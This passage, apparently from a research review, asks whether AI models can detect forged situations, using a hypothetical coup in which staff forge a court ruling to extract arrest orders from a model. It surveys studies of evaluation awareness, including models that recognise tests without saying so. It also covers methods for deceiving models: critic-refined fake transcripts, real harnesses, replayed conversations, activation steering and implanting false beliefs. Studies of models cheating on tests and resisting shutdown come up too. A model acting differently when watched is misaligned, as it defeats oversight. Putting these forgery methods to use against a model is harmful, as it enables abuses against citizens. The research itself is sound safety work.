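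These systems have a different purpose from Christiano's. They hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, while the company keeps the weights in readable form. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who published open-source software for running Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts, assume that the server may try to learn the prompt but will follow the protocol. One could not expect a coup plotter to follow it. The user also holds the key that decrypts the result. A sealed model would have no such user, so it would need the obfuscated controller, and obfuscation "remains far from practical", as Suegami, Bottazzi and Park wrote in *Diamond iO* (2025). *Machina iO*, a plan from PSE, a research group linked to the Ethereum blockchain, includes a 2026 goal of obfuscating programs that take at least 64 bits of input, which is eight characters of text.

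The encryption might also fail later. All proposals for standardising fully homomorphic encryption rely on mathematical problems about lattices, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers describes the computation needed to attack current standards as "galactic" but expects improvements soon. Someone who stole a sealed model could store it and wait for a better attack.

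Christiano imagined that a digital person would arrange the encryption and hope to destroy every unprotected copy. With a language model, the developer would have to do the encrypting and would start with an unprotected copy. The scheme could therefore protect the model from a thief or a customer, but it would protect the model from the developer only if the developer gave up the original. The developer would also have to accept a slower model and could no longer monitor its reasoning for signs of danger. Soares, considering the problem from the developers' side, thought they would have lost if an AI ever learned to think under homomorphic encryption.

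The staff could rerun the model even if the seal were perfect. Christiano notes that an attacker could save a snapshot of a person and try a billion different inputs until one produced the desired response. He concludes that people in such homes "still can't really trust the basic nature of their reality". To prevent this, he suggests adding a small tamper-proof device that numbers and signs each input. The controller would refuse any input without the correct next number, so nobody could replay an earlier moment. The model would then need to trust the device's maker and have the maker's public key.

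### A public chain as a witness

One reader replied that a blockchain could do part of this job. Digital people would refuse to run unless they could read a popular blockchain and post messages to it. Suppose such a person posts a message and then sees many new blocks on top of it. An old copy of the chain can't contain the message, so either the chain is live or somebody has used a great deal of computing power to fake the new blocks.

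The reply lists four ways an attacker could get around this. The attacker could control a large share of the world's computing power, work in a distant future where computing is cheap, run the person much more slowly than the person believes, or show one fake chain to many victims.

A language model is easy to run slowly. The staff could let it choose its message, pause it for a hundred days while they mined the blocks, and then show it the blocks. If the model posts before it reads the ruling, they could reuse the same forged blocks for every corrected version of the file, as long as it posts the same message each time. The model would do better to post a hash of the file after reading it, since each correction would then require new blocks.

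The reply also suggests a defence against reruns. The person regularly posts their name and a hash of their state, waits for more blocks, and refuses to continue if the chain contains too many of their own messages. This limits the number of copies that differ from each other, but not the number of exact copies. It would do little for a commercial model, which runs in a great many sessions at once for ordinary reasons. The model would also need a tool to search the chain, and the staff might control that tool.

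The reader's last suggestion was to put news articles on the chain. This wouldn't prevent fake news, but it would stop a controller from easily showing different histories to different minds. The staff would have to either publish their four reports where the newspapers could see them and object, or forge the blocks. A model could refuse to rely on any report of the ruling that hadn't been on the chain for at least a day. But newspapers don't currently publish on the chain, so the model would also reject every genuine report.

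## Experiments on whether models can tell tests from real use

A model rarely receives court rulings with signatures it can check, so it usually has to judge them by ordinary clues such as wording, layout and the kind of help someone wants. Researchers measure how well models use such clues by showing them *transcripts* (full records of an interaction, including any tool calls and their results) and asking which ones came from tests.

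### The first large comparison

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues, from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and the safety lab Apollo Research, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half came from tests and half from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Each half contained equal numbers of chats and "agentic" tasks, in which a model uses tools. Nine models classified every transcript, answering five differently worded questions about each, and two people did the same for comparison.

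The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on chats. The human reviewers did better on both, with 0.81 on chats and 0.996 on agentic tasks.

People could separate the agentic tests from real work almost without error, which suggests that the tests were easy to recognise. A model's 0.95 on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a forgery that people find convincing. Chats are harder to classify because they contain fewer clues. A chemistry question, for example, might come from an exam set or from a student who is stuck.

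All the models guessed "test" more often than the transcripts justified, and the newer ones were no better in this respect. The AUROC doesn't measure this bias because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model raised its score for every transcript by the same amount, its AUROC would stay the same, but it would mistake real use for a test much more often.

The team also asked what each test was for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 93% of the time when told that a transcript came from a test, and 84% of the time without that hint. When it had to answer in its own words, also without the hint, it identified the purpose nearly half the time.

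### Twelve models and a better choice of questions

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Many of the real-use transcripts were coding-agent sessions that people had chosen to publish, and others came from public chat collections. The tests included several that developers use to assess new models before release.

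Needham's team had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to all nine models. Li and colleagues thought this might underrate the other models. They dropped one question because it assumed that real use always involves a human, when a program that sorts emails can also use a model. They kept the other four and wrote 16 more. Most of the 20 ask directly whether the transcript comes from a test. A few ask indirectly, for example whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone.

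For each model, the researchers tried all 21,699 sets of one to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the set with the highest AUROC. A transcript's suspicion score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "test". With so many sets, the best one could have scored well by chance, so for four models the researchers also scored the chosen questions on transcripts they had held back. The chosen questions still did better than random ones. Compared with Needham's five questions, they raised the AUROC by 0 to 0.08, depending on the model.

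A model can give seemingly opposite answers about the same transcript, depending on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its own attempts at SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks. The model almost always answered that somebody wanted a practical task done when asked about the motive, and that the task came from a benchmark when asked about its origin. Both answers can be true, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks.

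| Developer | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba | One open-weight model each | 0.78 to 0.81 |

For each of the three American companies, the newest model scored highest. The most recent model in the table dates from March 2026, so today's models may well do better.

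Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. They add that this holds only if the question doesn't create the suspicion it measures and the model answers honestly. Needham's team found models that took the question as a sign of a test. If the question raises suspicion equally in every case, the AUROC stays the same, but it might raise suspicion most in ambiguous cases of real use. Nobody has yet checked whether the models answer honestly.

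The limit applies only to reading a finished transcript. None of the models in these experiments could question the people in the transcript, but a model in the middle of the coup plot could question the supposed clerk.

### Real sessions that looked like tests

In one experiment, Li and colleagues took real coding sessions that people had held with six models, and had each model judge about 50 sessions from every model in the group. Since all the sessions were real, the suspicion scores should not have depended on which model had worked in them, but the model's identity explained 11.25% of the variance. Every judge found the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

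The users of different models might have asked for different things, so the researchers cut each session down to the user's first message and scored it twice, once with the original model's reply and once with a reply the judge had written. Claude's sessions still looked the most genuine with the original replies, but they looked the most like tests when the judges' replies were used instead. The way Claude wrote had made its sessions look more genuine, by more than enough to offset how test-like its users' requests looked.

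The judges were therefore responding partly to the assistant's style, which is not evidence about whether the user or the task is real. This can distort comparisons between models, because real transcripts mostly from Claude would look easier to tell apart from tests. When the team partly corrected for this effect, the AUROC of the six models they checked rose by 0.03 to 0.07.

The same experiment gives a rough false-alarm rate. The average suspicion score was about 0.5, so the judges answered "test" to about half the questions about real people's work. The experiment used only two questions, the same for every judge, and better ones might produce fewer false alarms. But if a model flagged 90% of artificial cases and 50% of real ones, an alarm would multiply the odds that a case was artificial by only 1.8, raising a suspicion of 1 in 100 to about 1.8 in 100.

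Three of the strongest models also judged 13 tests one by one. They found Petri the hardest to recognise. Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model invents the user and all the tool results for another, which makes it the closest of the 13 to a fabricated world. Claude Opus 4.6 still answered "test" to 91% of the questions about its Petri transcripts and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 97%, but GPT-5.4 did so for only 62%.

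### The task and the surroundings

A Petri scenario can look artificial because the invented tool results are poor or because the story is improbable. The UK AI Security Institute's case study separated these two causes. Souly and colleagues had an AI summarise the tasks from coding sessions by the institute's staff, then had models do the same tasks in a simulated environment. Because the tasks were the same, any extra suspicion had to come from the simulated environment. Most models did worse than chance in this comparison, although all of them could recognise the sabotage scenarios.

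Style may have confounded the comparison. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. That might be one reason several models mistook the real session for the test.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be impossible to remove, because models don't yet do much work in which sabotage would be a serious danger. They don't think this ruins such tests, because the same suspicion would arise if models did the same work in real use.

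The institute also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test or a trick without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Models made fewer such remarks on tasks with ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics, than on work to change a model's values. The count included passing remarks, and models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if it were real.

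GPT-5 never mentioned a test. This is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because the institute couldn't read the model's reasoning and the model writes little while using tools.

### Which clues models use

Some models in Needham's study cited formatting, synthetic web pages or "flags" (strings hidden in a hacking exercise for the solver to find) as signs of a test. The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes named the benchmark. Naming it depends on training text that contained the test or descriptions of it, so this ability would not help a model detect a fabricated ruling written last week.

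Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied how these clues vary with a model's size. They asked six small open-weight models to classify prompts and explain their verdicts, then had a larger model sort the explanations into types. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, over 90% of the explanations concerned the format of the prompt or artificial details such as made-up names. In the largest models, with around 12 billion weights, about 60% did, and about 35% were based on remembered benchmarks or on reasoning about why somebody would send such a prompt.

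A model's explanation of its verdict may not match what the verdict was based on, so Singh and Chaudhary also calculated how much each token contributed to the verdict in two Phi-3 models. In the smaller model, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect, which is consistent with it reacting to a few formatting marks. In the larger model, the same share accounted for about 45%, so its verdict depended more on the prompt as a whole. Six small models from three families are weak evidence for a general law, especially since the models in commercial use are far larger.

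Strong models can draw different conclusions from the same clue. One transcript in *EvalDetectBench* comes from GDPval, a test made up of office tasks. The task is to make a spreadsheet of profits and losses, and the prompt mentions that somebody will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task to be real use, reasoning that real work also gets reviewed. It was wrong about this transcript, but the same reasoning would have kept it from mistaking real work for a test in an office where a manager grades people's work.

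### Looking inside the model

Asking a model whether it is being tested may lead it to suspect a test, and waiting for it to raise the possibility may miss a suspicion it doesn't state. Researchers with access to the weights can instead examine the model's internal computation. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen so that the sum is high for one kind of text and low for another.

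Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes for six open-weight models. They took 16 tasks from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, each in two versions that differed only in framing, for example "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer they subtracted the activations for the test version from those for the real version and averaged the 16 differences:

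v = average of (a_real − a_test)

To score a new prompt, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching number in v, added the products, and divided the sum by the length of v. A high score means the prompt resembles real use.

The researchers tested the probes on real ChatGPT messages from the WildChat collection and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In all six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Probes at several other layers did worse than guessing, especially in the two Olmo models. Olmo's developers have published versions from successive stages of training. The probes could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the earliest version, which was trained only to predict text, and separated them better after the next stage.

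These results don't prove that the models had recognised a test, because benchmark questions and real messages also differ in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make it less likely that the probe picked up those differences, but Heidari and colleagues cite earlier warnings that prompt format can produce this kind of result.

They then used GPT-5.4 to check 3,000 answers by each model to questions from MASK for any sign that the model thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of the answers contained none. The probe's scores also only weakly predicted which prompts would produce such remarks. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, close to what random weights achieved.

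Three of the four models talked more about tests when the researchers pushed them towards the test side by adding the probe's direction to their activations as they ran. One model's score rose by as much as 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction is evidently related to the idea of a test, but pushing a model towards an idea may make it talk about that idea whether or not it had suspected anything before.

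### Awareness that models leave unstated

A model's remarks in its reasoning or answers can understate how often it recognises tests. The UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to show that models can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often.

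To study silent awareness, researchers need to know when it occurs. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to signal when it believes it is being tested. They used about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. Afterwards, its reasoning almost never mentioned tests, but it still printed the sign.

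They then tried to use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, and two other techniques reached 0.72 and 0.63. A probe built the way Heidari and colleagues built theirs scored 0.49, no better than guessing. So a probe that separates benchmark questions from real messages on average can still fail to show whether a model has taken a particular prompt for a test.

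This matters for anyone hoping to tell from a model's internals whether it has detected a fabricated world. The trained model was an artificial case, but in some ways an easy one, because it responded to obvious clues and stated its conclusion a little later.

### Figures from the developers

AI companies now report on test awareness in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% of cases during training. For Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic describes the rate of such remarks as significantly higher than in earlier models.

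Anthropic also searches its models' activations for signs of test awareness that they don't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in simulated conversations, signs of awareness appeared in the activations alone in 6.5% of turns, in the text alone in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. The model thus put its awareness into words in only about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of it.

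Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading activations examine the transcripts of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model with such a figure. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to shape a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the results.

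| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

All these transcripts came from tests, so the table contains no false alarms and can't show whether the models would suspect real users less. The scores also depend on readings of internal activity. Donnelly and colleagues found such readings unreliable in their own model, though with different tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes.

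OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a broader behavior, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model can do this without thinking its situation is fake, as an employee may think about an appraisal while doing real work. OpenAI has also warned that such reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes. Heidari and colleagues say that Google reported test awareness in Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, and that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another company's model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

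### A familiar exam and a false world

Most of the tests in these experiments are undisguised. A multiple-choice question about anatomy is an exam question no matter who sends it, so a model that recognises it as one has not detected a deception. Donnelly and colleagues distinguished between recognising an undisguised test and detecting a disguised one when they read the reasoning of the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B, before they trained it to print the sign.

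| Source of the prompts | Suspects that somebody is testing it | Remarks that this is a test question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 1.5% | 44.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated workplace dilemmas) | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The model often recognised exam questions as such, but almost never suspected that someone was testing it. It suspected the sender mainly when given harmful requests or simulated dilemmas, which are closer to the forged ruling.

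When Nadeau reviewed the subject, the most direct study he could find of models' unprompted remarks compared two sets of invented requests. The last row adds the missing comparison between invented and real requests. Qwen voiced suspicion in 13.5% of the simulated dilemmas and 9.5% of the messages from real people. If those rates held for court rulings, a spontaneous suspicion would raise a 1% chance of forgery to about 1.4%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because people in WildChat try tricks on the model to see how it responds. The comparison also covers only one mid-sized model.

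The version trained to print the sign marked 99.7% of MMLU questions as tests, but only 0.1% when Donnelly and colleagues added a statement to the system prompt that this was not an evaluation. The statement also brought the rate below 1% on every other set of prompts they tried it on. The opposite statement raised the share of real users' messages that the model marked as tests from 14.8% to 62.1%. The researchers had trained this model to tie the sign to the idea of evaluation, so such statements may have less effect on an ordinary model. But whoever controls a model's inputs also writes its system prompt, and can add either statement.

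## How well a determined controller can forge a scenario

A controller can easily write "this is not an evaluation" in the system prompt. It worked well on the model that Donnelly and colleagues had trained, but a model that already suspects a forger has little reason to believe the sentence. A controller who wants a more effective method can learn from the people who build safety tests, because they also want models to mistake invented situations for real ones and they publish their success rates. Some improve the invented material or replace it with genuine records, while others alter the model.

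The usual measure is the *realism win rate*, the share of pairs in which a judge picks an artificial transcript as more realistic than a real one. The judge is often another copy of the model under test. A perfect forgery would score 50%, because the judge could only guess. The judge has an easier task than the model that receives the court's ruling, because that model has no genuine file to compare it with and doesn't know how many such files are forged.

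### A copy of the model as critic

In Petri, the model that invents the user and the tool results is the auditor, and the model under test is the target. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, let the auditor consult copies of the target before every move:

1. The auditor drafts its next move, for instance an email from a manager or the result of a search.
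2. A copy of the target criticises the draft and explains what would make the conversation look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of each move, put each draft through two rounds of criticism, and ran a knockout tournament among the resulting four. Each move took about 31 model calls. The researchers tried this on 149 scenarios of up to 30 moves and compared the results with 20 real ChatGPT conversations.

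| Target and judge | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four models became easier to fool, but none came close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Sonnet 4.6 still picked out the fake in 74% of pairs, so the total variation distance between the fakes and the real conversations was at least 0.28. Some of that distance probably came from the subject matter, because the scenarios were about misconduct and most real conversations are not.

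Weaker models were much worse at telling forgeries from real conversations. In a separate experiment with a stronger auditor and eleven rounds of criticism, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the forgery more convincing than the real conversation rose from 66% to 83%. These were not perfect forgeries, since reversing Haiku's verdicts would have given the right answer 83% of the time, but a controller who only wants to fool Haiku doesn't need perfect ones.

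In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for voicing suspicion fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, yet it could still pick out the fake in 89% of pairs when asked. Staff who judged their forgery by what the model wrote would think it had worked completely. They might be right about that session, because a model that can recognise a fake when asked may not look for one unprompted.

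Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether the extra computing would be better spent on retrying. They gave the auditor 235 moves and let it go back and take a different approach at any point. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of these attempts averaged a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for criticism on the same scenarios. But the target's worst behavior across the attempts was worse than anything criticism typically produced. A coup plotter wants the arrest orders rather than realism for its own sake, so retrying may serve him better.

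### What criticism does to the plot

Each scenario starts from a short brief describing the behaviour to test, and criticism tended to make the auditor stray from it. The average score for keeping to the brief fell slightly for three of the models. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the scenario's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques for GPT-5.5's scenarios, the auditor kept to the brief again, though the researchers tried this on only ten scenarios.

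The staff would have the same problem. If they asked a copy of the model how to make their file more believable, it might well reply that a president's office doesn't normally ask for the arrest of opposition legislators and suggest a different request. They could follow its advice about the newspapers and the clerk, but they would still have to ask for the arrests.

They can, however, hide the request in routine work. The refined scenarios were less blunt and built up more slowly. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm more often when somebody with plausible authority presented it as part of a routine task, and in many cases it had already noted the problem in its reasoning. In the ordinary versions of the same scenarios, the auditor stated the harm openly and the model refused. The official might therefore begin with a few days of letters and timetables, mention the ruling in passing, and then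 ask the model to fill in the names on some forms. GPT-5.5 did not become more compliant in the refined scenarios.

These results don't show that Sonnet 4.6 believed the scenarios. It may have helped because the request looked small, regardless of what it thought of the people asking.

### Genuine software and documents

A programming agent normally works inside a *harness*, software that supplies the system prompt, defines the tools and adds reminders during the work. Petri's auditor usually has to invent all of this. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead ran the target inside a real harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and intercepted the traffic between the harness and the model so that the auditor could still control what happened. On 24 coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Three other models gained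 one or two percentage points, which could be chance. Adding four rounds of criticism raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%.

The scenarios still involved things like sabotage, which rarely come up in real coding work. To remove that clue, the researchers began audits with the first messages from 50 real sessions and compared each imitation with the original. Neither the harness nor criticism alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found that most models did worse than chance in a similar comparison, but they tested earlier models and used different imitations. Relying on either result for a model released next year would be unwise.

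The president's staff have an advantage over people who make tests. If the office already uses the model, then the harness, the document store and the colleagues' names are all real, and the staff only have to add a forged ruling.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how much genuine material helps by giving the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. In their five scenarios, a user asks the target to fix a bug without touching the tests, but one test is impossible to pass, so the target may cheat by changing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the auditor, the target and the judge. The library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the target cheated about as often as before.

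The judge's explanations suggest why the library helped. With it, the judge made one common objection, that the material was "too clean", much less often. But the judge complained slightly more often about inconsistent tool results, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

Kissane and colleagues also tried a more dramatic scenario, in which the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it and has a chance to stop its own shutdown. With the library alone, the win rate was near zero. A more detailed and plausible brief raised it to 15.0%, and the brief and library together reached 19.3%. A companion experiment, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, had a similar result with invented users. A tool made single messages harder to distinguish from real ones, but it didn't help with long conversations, because the judge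 was responding to the structure of the story and the harm in it.

This might seem to protect a model against the coup plot, whose story is as dramatic as they come. But Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other. It tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests, although real people had written all of them. A genuine order from the constitutional court would presumably lose such a comparison too. (Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so a forger and an honest official would both do well to know which model they are dealing with.)

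### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that uses almost no invented material. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had a model write the next reply. Everything the model reads is genuine, but the user is no longer there. OpenAI uses the replies to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release.

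The researchers compared real use, replays and conventional tests for GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model classified the transcripts, and monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested or about how somebody would check its work.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
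| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 was no more suspicious of the replays than of real users. When the model begins its reply, its context is a conversation that somebody really had, so the total variation distance between replayed and real contexts is close to zero, and no amount of intelligence would help the model tell them apart. The comparison also favoured the method, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. A newer model continuing one of them might notice that the earlier replies weren't in its style.

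The 5.38% is a false-alarm rate measured on about 300,000 real conversations. Many of the false alarms came from conversations in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, so those errors are somewhat understandable.

Replaying real conversations works because it changes nothing in them, so it can't produce the coup file: no real conversation contains a ruling that the court never issued. Real logs also contain few comparable cases. OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

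A controller could combine the two by replaying real work and adding one invented item at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a method called LURE, which replays a real session with an agent, appends a test question, and comes close to the realism of genuine conversations. The staff could do the same with a month of the office's real correspondence, forging only the last document. The model's attention would then be spread over a lot of material that gives no cause for suspicion.

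### Simulated tools with inside knowledge

A replay becomes harder when the model uses tools, because a new reply may call for a search or a file that the original conversation never needed. The files may have changed since then, and developers don't want an untested model to act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent the tool results instead, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with its coding agent. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

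- the original session, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same request
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to the network services involved

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then read the shared beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all four kinds, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

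This is the best forgery of tool results in the published research, but it covered only one turn, and the judge was no stronger than the forger. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and they had records of what the real tools had returned. They point out that the original session becomes less useful when the new model acts differently from what was recorded.

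The president's staff would have similar records for their own office, so they could imitate its calendar and document store very well. To imitate the court's registry, they would need past queries and answers, which an office that deals with the court every week might have. They would still have no record of how the registry responds to questions about this case.

Small errors in a simulation can matter even if the model's output never mentions them. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A model may behave differently in a forged setting for reasons unrelated to suspicion, so staff who rehearse on a rough copy of their own system could find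 that the model behaves differently in the real one.

### Steering

A controller with the weights can leave the file alone and work on the reader. In *activation steering*, a program replaces h, the list of activations at some layer, with:

h + λv

Here v is a list of the same length that represents an idea, and λ sets how strongly to apply v. For example, v could be the direction that Heidari and colleagues calculated from prompts about users and evaluators.

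In 2025, Hua and colleagues, who wrote the prompts that Heidari's team used, proposed steering models that recognise tests so that they act as if in real use. Other experiments, like Heidari's, have steered models in the opposite direction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20b, with features related to scheming made it more aware of being evaluated. Features related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, had about the same effect.

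That last result suggests that a direction can control more than one idea. A controller who pushed a model towards "this is real" might also change how eager it was to please, and might not know by how much. Pushing too hard can also damage the model's work, and the researchers discarded any setting in which more than 10% of the code it wrote was invalid.

Steering the model away from the idea that it is being tested also solves only part of the staff's problem. The model might still conclude, correctly, that it is in real use in a president's office and that somebody there has forged a ruling. To prevent this, the staff would have to make it believe the ruling is genuine.

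### Teaching a model a false fact

*Synthetic document finetuning* tries to create such a belief through further training. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and news reports that take a false claim for granted, and the target model then trains on them as it once trained on ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Believe It or Not*, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They implanted one fact at a time by training the model on 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

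The researchers tested 24 false facts of four kinds, ranging from plausible to absurd. For each kind, they checked whether the model used the facts in its work, whether it defended them when challenged, and whether its activations represented them as true.

| Kind of false fact | Example | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Firmly |
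| Event before training ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Firmly in most cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Well, though activations gave it away |
| Plain absurdity | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Poorly under scrutiny |

The tests measured indirectly whether models used the implanted facts. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) had to write software for an oven or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models applied the implanted facts in such tasks, sometimes when the task was several steps removed from the fact.

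To test how firmly a model held the false belief, the researchers told it that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. This made only a slight difference. Four rounds of argument with another model also had little effect, except on the more absurd facts. In a smaller experiment, they had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The extra thinking did not reliably weaken the false beliefs.

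The researchers trained probes on the activations of a small Llama model that had learned 20 false and 20 true facts in this way, searching for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the events dated after the model's training and three of the five recent events from before it. The misses on the later events are weaker evidence that implanting works, because many of those events were plausible to the model before they were implanted.

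A court ruling dated last week is among the easiest documents to forge. Staff with access to the model's weights could first train it on invented news reports, law-review articles and parliamentary debates about the case, so that when they show it the ruling, its memory supports the forgery instead of exposing it.

An implanted fact may also make a model easier to deceive about other things. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as the Ondari River. On average, the original model, Qwen3-8B, gave an invented thing a 0.8% probability of being real. The average was 34.3% across 25 copies that had each learned a single false fact. The copies were as sure as the original that real things were real.

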